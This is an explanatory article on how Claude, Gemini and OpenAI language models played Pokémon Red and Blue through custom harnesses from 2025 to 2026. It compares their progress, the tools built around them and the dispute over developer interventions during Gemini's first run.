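# Frontier Language Models Playing Pokémon, 2025 Onward

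## The game and how a language model plays it

Since February 2025, language models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have tried to play Pokémon video games from beginning to end, mostly on public livestreams. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text, and lately images, and produces text in response to input. Claude, Gemini and the GPT models are the best-known families. To play, the model receives a picture of the screen and writes what to do next, and other software presses the buttons. The first streams used *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, two nearly identical 1990s games for Nintendo's Game Boy.

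People do not find these games hard. An average player finishes Red in about 26 hours, according to Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). The first models on stream took far longer than that to get through a few towns, though later ones finished the game. Almost every decision is easy on its own, but a run involves thousands of them, and an early mistake can slow progress for days. The runs have therefore become a popular way to watch how a model handles a long task.

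### Pokémon Red and Blue

The player guides a boy through the region of Kanto, which the screen shows from above as a grid of square tiles. Numbered routes connect the towns, with caves, forests and stretches of sea between them. Every door, ladder and cave mouth leads to a separate map. Near the start, a professor lets the boy choose one of three Pokémon, creatures that fight for their trainer. The player builds a team of up to six by catching more.

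Wild Pokémon attack at random in tall grass, in caves and on water. The player can fight them, catch them or run. Other trainers stand along the routes and challenge anyone who crosses their line of sight, and the player can't run from these battles. Each turn in a battle, the player picks one of a Pokémon's moves (up to four), uses an item or swaps in another team member. Types matter a great deal. For example, water beats fire and electricity beats water. Winning earns experience, which raises a Pokémon's level and strength. Damage stays after the battle and each move has limited uses, so the player has to return regularly to a Pokémon Center, where healing is free.

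If every Pokémon on the team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and wakes up at the last healing point. A blackout never ends the game, and it can be a way out of a cave.

Eight towns have a gym, and beating each gym's leader earns a badge. With all eight badges, the player can go through Victory Road to the Indigo Plateau and face the Elite Four (four strong trainers in a row) and then the Champion. A player who beats all five enters the Hall of Fame. Below, a run means one attempt from a new save file, and completion means reaching the Hall of Fame.

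Much of the difficulty for a language model comes from the obstacles between gyms. Small trees, boulders and water stop the player until a Pokémon on the team knows the right move, and these moves come from five items called Hidden Machines, or HMs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models of that name, divides the task into four steps: get the HM, find a Pokémon that can learn the move, put it on the team and teach it the move. Each step may require another errand. For example, an aide hands over the HM for Flash, which lights up dark caves, only after the player has caught ten kinds of Pokémon. Other barriers require a key, a conversation or, for the thirsty guards around Saffron City, a drink from a vending machine.

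Ten places come up again and again in accounts of the runs. In the usual order they are:

1. Viridian Forest, a maze of trees before the first gym.
2. Mt. Moon, a cave of several floors with many ladders.
3. Cerulean City, home of the second gym, where the road onward opens only after a visit to a man named Bill.
4. The S.S. Anne, a ship whose captain gives the player the HM for Cut.
5. The Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement with floor tiles that send the player spinning across the room.
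6. Erika's gym, the fourth, behind a tree that needs Cut.
7. Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building with doors that need a Card Key.
8. The Safari Zone, a park with a limit of 500 steps per paid visit, and the source of Surf and Strength.
9. The Cinnabar Mansion, a ruin full of switches that holds the key to the seventh gym.
10. Victory Road, a cave of boulder puzzles before the Elite Four.

Players can complete some of the listed tasks in a different order. For example, they can beat Erika before entering the hideout or leave Silph Co. until after the Safari Zone. The game seldom indicates which task comes next.

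### Why Anthropic chose it

David Hershey works at Anthropic with client companies that build agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks without a person directing each move. He began connecting Claude to Pokémon Red in June 2024 as a side project. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how Claude handles work that lasts "a very long period of time". Part of the inspiration was *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, which an anonymous Australian programmer started on the streaming site Twitch in February 2014. Viewers typed button presses into the chat, which controlled the game, and a crowd of about 1.16 million people finished Pokémon Red in a little over 16 days. The AI streams use the same format, with one model playing instead of a crowd.

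The game also suits a language model because it mostly waits while the player thinks, which gives the model time to write a paragraph before each move. Its badges provide a ready-made measure of progress. Hershey made both points in Latent Space's podcast interview *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*, as summarized in Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*.

At first, a Claude model leaving the hero's house was notable enough for Anthropic employees to report to colleagues. The Information reported in February 2025 that Hershey tried each new Claude model on the game and that following its progress had become a pastime at the company. That same week, Anthropic opened the stream to the public with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, told the outlet that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal. Hershey doubted that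 Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. He expected it to fail in the Safari Zone, which limits the player's steps, because it had already been poor at finding short routes in Mt. Moon.

Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon. In the same month, a small specialised neural network beat Pokémon Red after training on the game by trial and error (Bradshaw, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, 2025). Hershey could have written out a route for Claude to follow, but he told Engadget that this would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which Anthropic knew it could do.

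A language model that wasn't trained to play Pokémon can still know a lot about it, because the internet is full of writing about the game. Claude could name the gym leaders in order before it started playing. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) argues that turning such knowledge into a long series of good decisions is a very different task from recalling it. That seems right for finding a path through a cave, but it is less clear for knowing which person to talk to next, where recall alone may save hours.

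Soon after the Claude stream began, Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built a similar system for Gemini and streamed its play. He chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red.

### One step of play

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer. Hershey describes a simple loop in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a stripped-down public version of his code. The software takes a screenshot, reads some facts from the game's memory and sends both to Claude. Claude answers with an explanation and commands, the software carries out the commands, and the loop starts again.

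In the first public version of the stream, each picture arrived with RAM data. The harness, the software around the model, copied this information straight from the game's memory, so the model did not have to read it off the screen. The blog post *claude plays pokemon*, which documents that version, gives an example from Mt. Moon. The player is on the first basement floor at coordinates (5, 8), with $2,351, one badge, ten Potions and fifteen Poké Balls. A Wartortle at level 20 has 28 of its 59 hit points left, and the data includes the remaining uses of each of its moves.

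Engadget recorded Claude's reasoning when it met a wild Zubat, a bat Pokémon common in caves, on its way to coordinates (24, 24). The model wrote that it "should flee from this battle to conserve resources". Writing this has no effect on the game, so the model must also make a tool call, a short instruction in a fixed format that the harness can execute. Here it would call the emulator tool with a list of buttons. If the cursor is in the top left corner of the battle menu, "down, right, A" selects the option to run. The harness presses the buttons, waits for the game to respond and returns a new screenshot with new RAM data. Escapes sometimes fail, so the model must check the screenshot to see whether it got away.

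The model receives no input between screenshots, so it does not see the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a wall. A person notices a blocked path at once, but the model has to infer it from two nearly identical pictures. If it fails to, it may plan its next move from a tile the character never reached.

A step is one such turn, including its reasoning and button presses. Karten and colleagues count an "action" similarly, as each time the model outputs button presses. Projects differ in how many presses one action can include, so their action totals can't be compared directly.

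### Why the model needs notes

Unlike a human player, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of earlier actions at every turn, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains. Each step adds more reasoning and another screenshot to that record.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, and this limit is called its context window. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 200,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Hershey's prompts stayed below that, at up to about 100,000 tokens by the figures in Summify's digest of the interview. The standing instructions took about 1,000 tokens and the notes at most 8,000, while recent conversation and screenshots filled most of the rest. After 30 messages the harness cleared the conversation, and the model then had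 access to earlier events only through what it had written down. Bradshaw estimated that Claude needed about 40 hours for ten thousand actions, and at that pace 30 messages cover less than ten minutes of play.

Claude wrote in two places. One was a detailed summary of recent events, which the harness requested just before it cleared the conversation and then used as the opening message of the next one. Zhang's system did the same for Gemini about every 100 turns, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the accumulated summaries again. Each compression loses detail, so a dead end that the model explored two days ago may shrink to half a sentence and then disappear, and the model may explore it again.

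Notes are the second place, and they last longer because they stay in place until the model changes them. In Hershey's system they formed a "knowledge base" with sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. *claude plays pokemon* reproduces one entry from Cerulean City. It lists three injured Pokémon by nickname, records where Claude had found an item on Route 4, and sets out a plan to heal the team and then look for the gym. It also places the player directly in front of the Pokémon Center, when he was actually outside an ordinary house. Claude realized this a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened. Until the model corrects such an error, every new prompt repeats it in the model's own words, presented no differently from the true entries around it.

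Gemini's early system had no free-form notes. Zhang's project page for viewers, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), still listed them as a to-do item in June 2025. The system had a written set of goals instead, along with a map that the harness filled in.

### The parts of a harness

Anthropic defines a harness as "the loop, tools, context management, and guardrails" around a model that turn it into a working agent. In the Pokémon streams, the harness also helps models compensate for their difficulty reading Game Boy graphics. The models mistake houses for Pokémon Centers and their own character for someone else. Hershey gave Claude access to the game's memory partly to limit the harm from misreading the screen.

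The simplest visual aid is a tile overlay, a grid drawn across the screenshot. Coordinates let the model name a square instead of describing it, and walkability data show which squares its character can enter. Both the Claude and Gemini streams had an overlay in spring 2025, but Bradshaw judged Gemini's labels more detailed and thought they gave it a significant advantage.

Gemini also had a minimap, which started blank and filled in as the player explored. The model received it as text, with labels for exits to other maps and for each known tile's type (water, grass, a tree that Cut removes) and number of visits. Some viewers called this cheating. Zhang replied that people build such maps in their heads and that language models could not yet do so. That is a fair point, but a map that software copies from the game's memory has far fewer gaps and errors than a person's mental map.

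A pathfinder works out a route to a chosen square. Claude's was ordinary code. The model named coordinates on the visible screen, and the code walked the shortest path there or returned an error if none existed. Gemini's was a second copy of Gemini, instructed to reason through a search procedure step by step. Bradshaw thought Claude's version was arguably better, since code does not miscount tiles. A reader replied under the article that Claude's tool only worked within the visible screen, so the model still had to choose which direction to go, while Gemini's could plan across a whole explored map. In a maze, Gemini's longer range probably matters more than the accuracy of Claude's code, because the exit is rarely on screen.

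The critic is another model call that reviews the player's behavior. Gemini's critic reviewed recent play every 25 turns, pointing out apparent errors and suggesting what to do next. Its suggestions came from the model's own memory of the game, with no outside guide to check them against, and Zhang warned viewers that they were often wrong. Claude's critic had the narrower job of checking the knowledge base for contradictions and stale entries after each summary.

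The last part of the setup is the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. Anthropic has described Claude's as mostly advice on using the tools, with a few reminders, such as not to trust its own knowledge of Pokémon. Gemini's gave the goal of beating the game, some general tips and an instruction to explore.

When a run goes well, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the harness. Karten and colleagues' main criticism of the public demonstrations is that they used different games and harnesses, and so could not separate the model's skill from the engineer's. Hershey said that he had deliberately avoided building the best possible Pokémon machine. The anonymous *Research Notes* (2025), which tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 on a basic version of Hershey's code, reports that the scaffolding mattered even more than expected.

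Harnesses have since become simpler. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes one of about 800 lines of code, built to test Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 had finished a later Pokémon game from screenshots alone. Each turn, the model gets one plain screenshot and its own notes, and it has two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting the notes. The overlay, RAM data, minimap, pathfinder and critic are gone. The model still has to write a summary every 20 turns because the screenshots fill the context window.

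## Claude's runs of Pokémon Red

Hershey first had Claude attempt Pokémon Red in June 2024, and about two years later, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game by beating the Champion. Most of the models from 2025 onward stopped either shortly after the third badge or in Victory Road, the last cave.

| Model | Period | Farthest point | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | before February 2025 | The hero's house | – |
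| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions | June and October 2024 | Just past the starting village | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's test | February 2025 | Third badge | About 35,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second public run | early 2025 | Second badge | Ended at 35,000 |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | May to autumn 2025 | No further than 3.7 in the story | – |
| Opus 4.5 | from late 2025 | Victory Road | About 230,000 shortly before the run ended |
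| Opus 4.6 | from early 2026 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there |
| Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | Completion | – |

### From the first house to the third badge

Anthropic published its first comparison in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chart in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) has a line for each Sonnet model, plotting milestones such as collecting an item, reaching a town or beating a gym leader against the number of interactions with the game. The line for Claude 3.0 Sonnet never rises, because the model could not find its way out of the house where the game begins. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. One reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalled also getting stuck there at eight or nine years old.

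According to Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept trying to run from battles that don't allow it, got stuck in a corner, and wrote a letter formally requesting a reset. The October version could beat the hero's rival, a boy who challenges the player near the start, and leave Pallet Town, the starting village. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* recounts a separate comparison by Anthropic, in which 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town after 14,000 steps and had written 31 memory files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon.

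Claude 3.7 Sonnet played much better than earlier Claude models. According to a company post that Futurism reproduced, an Anthropic researcher tried an early version, which beat Brock, the first gym leader, within hours and Misty, the second, days later. Claude earned the third badge, from Lt. Surge in Vermilion City, after about 35,000 actions, which Bradshaw estimated was perhaps 140 hours of play, or nearly a month of full-time work.

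Anthropic credited the gain to extended thinking, an option that lets the model reason at length before it answers, and to training on agent tasks. It said the new model was better at trying several strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions. The chart can't show how much each cause contributed, because the older models had neither the option nor the same training. It has one line per model, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts each line represents.

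The same model did worse on the public stream than in the test, which is a reason for caution about the test result. The first public run was little more than a trial. The second ended after 35,000 actions with two badges, though the model had earned three in the test with about the same number. Claude spent 78 hours of that second run in Mt. Moon. Bradshaw writes that the run reached Vermilion City but failed because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. These claims are hard to reconcile, since the road to Vermilion opens only after the visit to Bill, though Bradshaw calls the account simplified. A viewer describing what seems to be the same run said it ended in Cerulean City, with Claude endlessly searching the southern wall. The stream's administrator said that "some runs just are cursed" and let viewers vote on a reset.

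Before the third run, Claude got a new memory system, with short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. It still took about 69 hours to get past Mt. Moon, and spent part of that time losing battles on purpose to escape the cave. It got through after the critic detected that Claude was stuck in a loop.

### Four models that got no further

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 followed in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. None of them got further in the story than Claude 3.7. When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it praised a "Navigation Guide" the model had written for itself while playing but gave no badge count. Hershey then told a Wired reporter that Opus 4 had won three badges, the same number as its predecessor. A reader's update under Bradshaw's article says that Opus 4.1 got permanently stuck in the early middle of the game and that Sonnet 4.5 was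 doing worse.

Two obstacles stopped these models for months: the Rocket Hideout, with its spinning floor tiles, and the tree in front of Erika's gym. A model can tackle them in either order but has to get past both.

The newer models generally reached these obstacles sooner, which was progress that a badge count doesn't show. The count stays flat while a model improves at everything except what blocks it, and may then rise quickly once the model gets past that obstacle.

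### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach Victory Road

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, was the first to get further. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 spent 78 hours there, which would be more than 19,000 actions at Bradshaw's estimate of 10,000 actions in 40 hours.

Claude was stuck in Erika's gym for about four days and 8,000 steps. It then left for the Rocket Hideout, where it got the Lift Key, which no earlier Claude model had done. It returned to the gym more than 13,000 steps after leaving and found the tree almost immediately.

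The most detailed account of what came next is *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), which a friend of Bradshaw's mostly wrote and Bradshaw edited. Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co. after about 29,000 steps and needed just over 50,000 more to get through it. It had been ignoring the Card Key, which lies on the floor like any other item. The Safari Zone, where Hershey had expected Claude 3.7 to fail, took only about 8,000 steps. Claude left without the item it needed to get Strength, but later used its notes to return quickly. The Cinnabar Mansion took 112,000 steps.

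Opus 4.5 then won its eighth badge and entered Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, which the model could not see. By then the run had taken about 230,000 steps, roughly 70 percent of them in Silph Co. and the Mansion. The first 49,000 steps took a little over 300 hours. At that pace, the whole run would have lasted about 1,400 hours, or two months without a break.

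The run ended at Victory Road because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and the stream started over with the new model. Opus 4.5 might eventually have gotten past it. Viewers had repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked for Hershey to step in, but each time Claude eventually stumbled on the solution. One follower expected it to finish the game given unlimited time. That seems possible, but the boulder puzzles get harder, and a model that can't see the target has to find it by trial and error.

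Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, roughly what Opus 4.5 had needed just to get to Silph Co. The exact ratio between the two runs means little, since an earlier lucky find in either of the two buildings could have saved Opus 4.5 tens of thousands of steps. The improvement is still clear, because Opus 4.5 had used about 37,000 steps on the Safari Zone and everything before Silph Co., more than Opus 4.6 needed to reach Victory Road.

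Opus 4.6 also kept tidier notes. In Anthropic's comparison at 14,000 steps, it had three badges and ten memory files sorted into folders, one of which listed lessons from its own failures.

None of this got Claude through Victory Road, the last cave, where it stayed for months. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possible positions for that. Viewers disagreed about why it got stuck. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says the model could not see the switches. One commenter replied that it often did see them but mistook them for items or decoration.

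### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.7 recognized the switches but still found the puzzles hard. It spent nearly a day on one before it kept pushing a boulder to the left, even though its notes and a saved screenshot both placed the switch on that side. It finished the game soon after Victory Road, losing a close match to the Champion, then buying healing items and winning on a later attempt.

*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* does not state the run's total steps or hours in its text. A total would be hard to compare with earlier ones because Opus 4.7 could enter longer button sequences in a single step.

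According to the post, Opus 4.7 won because its improved vision happened to be what the last obstacle required, not because of a big leap in intelligence, and it was not better than Opus 4.6 at every part of the game. Opus 4.7 gave up on dungeons more readily than earlier models, which helped when it was stuck but also led to a lot of extra travel. For example, it had trouble in the dark Rock Tunnel and left to fetch Flash, which didn't help because the harness was already marking which tiles it could walk on.

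Luck may have helped too. When earlier Claude models became confused, they had often used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles. When Opus 4.7 picked up the item that teaches Dig, none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thought this luck was important. Another thought Dig would have wasted time without ending the run, because Claude had written down its puzzle solutions well enough to repeat them.

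*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the win as an accumulation of smaller advances. *On getting unstuck* (2026) also found no single moment when Claude became competent, and argues that memory, spatial reasoning and the ability to look beyond an immediate goal improved together until they were just good enough. The runs by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 support this, since one was far faster than the other but both stopped in the same cave. A viewer who followed the Metaculus forecasting question wrote that the expected date had been around May or June since February, which suggests that the win surprised few viewers.

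The post about the win is framed as a farewell to the Pokémon Red project. The next Claude completion that Anthropic publicized, in June 2026, was Fable 5's run of *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. Anthropic released a time-lapse video of that run and did not present it as part of the Twitch stream.

### How the harness changed

Hershey told Engadget that he had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the original software, including the overlay. The first public version also had RAM data, a knowledge base, a critic and a navigation tool limited to the visible screen.

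The memory system changed most often. In the third public run, the collection of files replaced the knowledge base. For Opus 4, Hershey replaced the collection with a single file that the harness provided, because managing many files had usually hurt Claude 3.7 more than it helped. He later loosened the limits on memory files again.

Several changes arrived with Opus 4.5. In an online comment, Joshua Levine quoted the stream's own change log, which lists most of them:

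- The navigation tool could now cross water with Surf, which no earlier Claude had needed.
- It treated spinning tiles and teleporters as obstacles. Previously a planned route could run over one by accident, and the model had no way of telling that this had happened.
- After a spin, the harness waited for the character to stop before it took the next screenshot.
- The tool recognized the side entrances of gatehouses, which it had previously marked as impassable.

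Around the same time, Hershey removed a number of prompts that he had tailored to the game.

For Opus 4.7 he added two tools. One enlarges a chosen part of the screen, which adds no information but often helps language models pick out details. The other saves all or part of a screenshot for later reference. In Cerulean City, Claude mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof, and later recognized the mistake from a saved screenshot. Claude could also press A several times in one step during conversations and in menus, where each press had previously taken a separate step.

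By then, the critic, the hints for interpreting the graphics and much of the general advice in the prompt were gone. Hershey had also lifted button-press restrictions meant to prevent mistakes. The harness for Opus 4.7 therefore gave Claude more tools but less guidance than the original one.

### How well the runs test the model itself

Followers of the stream, including Bradshaw, have called it the purest public test of a language model's own ability at Pokémon. Hershey had that aim from the start, telling Engadget that he wanted to get as close as possible to giving a model a game with "no preparation, no guidance". The long stalls are evidence that he meant it. Claude spent months in front of the Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym, and later in Victory Road, although a sentence from Hershey could have solved the problem.

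Claude's setup was "purest" only relative to other streams. Claude never played from the picture alone, since the harness also provided information such as where it could walk. The setup also didn't keep its lead in simplicity. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with a harness of comparable strength about two months before Claude's win.

The larger difficulty is that Hershey tended to change the harness when he changed the model. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude to get through the Rocket Hideout, but it was also the first whose navigation tool avoided spinning tiles, so the tool may account for some of the improvement. Even with the tool, Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps stuck at one group of spinning tiles. The improvement at Erika's gym probably came from the model, because none of the listed harness changes helps a model notice a tree.

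Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably doesn't explain the final win, even though Hershey added it after two models had failed to make use of the switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* concludes that the saved screenshots were not decisive either. One viewer thought the extra button presses had mattered more, which is plausible, though nobody has measured their effect. Wild Pokémon attack constantly in Victory Road, and each escape now took fewer steps, which left more of Claude's context window for the puzzles.

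Running Opus 4.6 on the newer harness would settle much of this. Several readers asked whether anyone had done so, and the reply was that Pokémon takes too long and costs too much to be a rigorous benchmark. Without such a run, the record shows large differences between models much more clearly than small ones. No listed change to the harness comes close to explaining Claude's improvement from 78 hours in Mt. Moon to about 1,000 steps. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are much harder to rank by their runs, because several things changed at once: Opus 4.7 had better vision, new tools, freer use of the buttons and no Dig.

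## Gemini and OpenAI runs of Pokémon Red and Blue

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, about a year before Claude finished Red. It was the first large language model to complete either game. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both completed Red later in 2025, and in early 2026 Gemini finished Blue again with much less help from its harness.

| Model | Game | Period | Time | Steps | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
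| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1 | Blue | March 28 to May 2, 2025 | 813 hours | About 106,500 | Changed during play |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 2 | Blue | From May 22, 2025 | 406.5 hours | 36,801 | Fixed |
| o3 | Red | 2025 | Over 15 days | 18,184 | Separate project |
| GPT-5 | Red | 2025 | About 7 days | 6,470 | Separate project |
| Gemini, later run | Blue | Early 2026 | – | – | No minimap or prepared solvers |

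### Gemini's first run

Joel Zhang, the independent developer behind Gemini Plays Pokémon, began streaming on March 28, 2025, soon after Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. He used the first run to develop, in public, a harness that could take the model through the whole game, and he wanted to know how little of the picture he needed to translate into text. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Harness* that the project started with an interface of screenshots and buttons. Zhang added the rest of the harness as Gemini ran into trouble.

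Gemini picked up occasional cues from the Game Boy screen but couldn't read it reliably, so Zhang had the harness copy facts from the game's memory and provide them as text. For part of the run he removed the screen images, and Gemini played about as well without them.

The Rocket Hideout was harder. On its third basement floor, the staircase looks close, but the player can reach it only by a long route across spinning tiles. Gemini kept leaving for other floors. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Zhang tried instructing it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. On April 14 he gave it the pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini that only plans routes, which got Gemini through the maze.

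The pathfinder could solve that maze on the first attempt, although it was the same model that had been failing there. It had the map and a single question to answer, with no battles or menus to handle, and no extra knowledge of the hideout. The model was therefore already able to solve the maze, but failed to do so in ordinary play, when it made one short move at a time.

Gemini needed 17 visits to the Safari Zone to collect both Surf and Strength. One visit failed because Gemini's bag was too full to accept an item it needed. Each visit costs 500 of the game's currency, so a player who fails too often can run out of money to get in.

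In Victory Road, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles by itself but made slow progress on the third and fourth. Zhang then made the last addition, a second specialist for boulders. Gemini beat the Champion after 813 hours of nearly continuous play over five weeks. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory.

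The total of about 106,500 steps is probably too low, because Zhang's timer and step counter were not running for roughly the first 48 hours. He later corrected the timer but not the step count, because he didn't know how many steps were missing. At the run's average pace, the missing steps would number between 6,000 and 7,000, too few to change any comparison with the second run.

Zhang left the stream on after the win, and Gemini soon got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave it had already crossed. One viewer suspected that Gemini's map was now a handicap because it no longer had the blank areas that had led Gemini to try new places the first time through.

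### The finished harness

Zhang kept the harness for the second run as it was at the end of the first. Each turn followed much the same loop as Claude's. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Gemini could also call one of the two specialists instead of choosing the buttons itself.

The map of explored areas contributed much to Gemini's progress. It counted visits to each tile, which helped Gemini explore systematically, since an unvisited ladder is an obvious place to go next. A model without such a map has to reconstruct the same information from its summaries, which rarely mention individual tiles.

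Gemini kept its plans in a list with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. It could change any of them at will. The model could save information for later use only in this list and in the summaries.

The summaries replaced the record of play about every 100 turns. Turns in the second run averaged about 40 seconds, so Gemini's detailed memory never covered much more than the past hour. Over the whole run, the harness must have requested nearly 370 summaries, and it further compressed the accumulated summaries about 36 times. Zhang said he did this to reduce the amount of text he sent to the model. It also helped because Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it can accept a million tokens, tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans when the record grew well past 100,000. This observation comes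 from watching the stream, and nobody measured the effect in a controlled test.

Every 25 turns, the critic, which Zhang called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions, so it saw each stretch of play about four times before the details disappeared. It could catch the player's passing slips, but because it was the same model reading the same record, it was poorly placed to correct misconceptions about the game that it shared with the player.

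Gemini called the pathfinder when it needed a route through a complicated area. The pathfinder could choose its own search method and had to check the route against the map. Breadth-first search, Zhang's example, works outward from the player, listing every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target, so the first route it finds is a shortest one. Ordinary code does this in an instant, but the pathfinder did it in writing, often over more than 100,000 tokens of context. It produced routes of up to 50 moves, with a few as long as 150. A reader of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* added that the pathfinder wasn't allowed to route through unexplored tiles.

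The boulder solver worked the same way, except that its prompt also described how boulders move, what the player has to achieve with them and what form the answer should take. The solver then simulated sequences of pushes until it found one that worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of both specialists' prompts, but Zhang decided that the model needed them.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 spent a long time in the same cave, Victory Road, and failed there because they did not recognize the floor switches or did not realize the switches mattered. Gemini's harness labeled the puzzle pieces on the map, and the solver's prompt included instructions for using them. Finding the pushes was still a real search problem, but Gemini did not have to work out what the puzzle was.

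### The interventions and the charge of cheating

Viewers accused Zhang of helping Gemini through the first run. Besides adding the two specialists, he made several kinds of change while the game was in progress:

- He rewrote the prompt repeatedly. One edit discouraged Gemini from planning routes across several floors at once, because it had begun to imagine connections that didn't exist. Another piece of advice was to use Surf on long trips that cross water.
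- He made the text labels on the screenshot more detailed.
- He limited the use of items that let the player escape from a dungeon, and he corrected glitches, as The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports.
- He gave the order to stay on the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout.
- He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key.

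The Lift Key opens the way to the gang's leader. In Red and Blue, the player has to beat the man who has it and then speak to him again. Zhang regards this as a bug, which the game's makers fixed in the later Yellow version. The extra step is easy to miss because most defeated trainers give the player nothing more. Claude Opus 4.5 eventually got the key on a stream whose developer did not intervene, so a model can find it unaided, but it might have taken Gemini days.

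In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang says that his changes to Gemini's harness were "not cheating." He says that they improved Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making, and that he never gave it a walkthrough or instructions for a particular area, except for the Lift Key. He also points out that Claude's harness was refined in a similar way before its stream began, when nobody could watch.

The last point is fair, since Hershey had been adjusting his software since June 2024 and kept changing it between runs. But the timing of changes matters. A developer who fixes the harness while the model is stuck will naturally fix whatever is blocking it, and the model then continues from the same spot with the obstacle partly removed. The pathfinder was a general tool, but Zhang introduced it when Gemini was at one particular maze, and the boulder solver was useful in only a few places in the game.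 The order to stay on one floor of the hideout is also hard to reconcile with Zhang's claim about instructions, though it had no effect because Gemini disobeyed it.

A reader also defended the first run as a realistic example of how people use AI, arguing that developers at companies notice where a model fails and add special handling. The run probably was a realistic demonstration of what a model and an attentive developer can do together, but it is weak evidence of what Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done if Zhang had started the stream and left it alone.

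### The second run

Zhang did a second run to answer that question. He started it on May 17 with a newer version of the model but abandoned it after five days, because Claude's stream was about to relaunch with Claude 4 and viewers wanted to watch the two models play side by side from the beginning. He restarted on May 22 with minor improvements to the harness and an empty memory, and this is the attempt that counts as the second run.

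This time Zhang would intervene only if a limitation of the system itself left Gemini permanently stuck, and he warned that he might need weeks to be sure of that. He would then improve the harness and start again from the beginning. This rule kept help out of the run in progress, but it also meant that if the harness had failed, the completed "second run" would have been a later one with a better harness.

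Gemini finished the second run in 406.5 hours and 36,801 steps, half the time of the first run and about a third of the steps. Steps fell more than time because each one took longer, about 40 seconds on average compared with 27 in the first run. The Safari Zone took five visits instead of 17. Gemini also completed the Seafoam Islands, a five-floor cave where the player drops boulders through holes to block fast currents on the floors below. This optional dungeon is perhaps the hardest in the game, and Gemini had bypassed it in the first run by sailing south from its home town. Gemini did worst at the end of the second run, where it needed seven attempts at the Elite Four and Champion.

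Several differences may explain why the second run was faster. Gemini had the pathfinder from the start instead of getting it at the Rocket Hideout, and the model was a newer version. The prompt now told Gemini to act like someone who had never played the game and to disregard what it remembered about events and locations. This was meant to stop it from acting on false memories, and it seems to have prevented some of these mistakes, but it may also have deprived Gemini of useful knowledge in a few important places. Luck also affects times greatly, as Claude's widely different times in Mt. Moon show. One run of each setup is not enough to tell how much each difference contributed. Early access to the tools is the most likely major cause, because Gemini lost so much time in the first run at obstacles that the tools later handled well.

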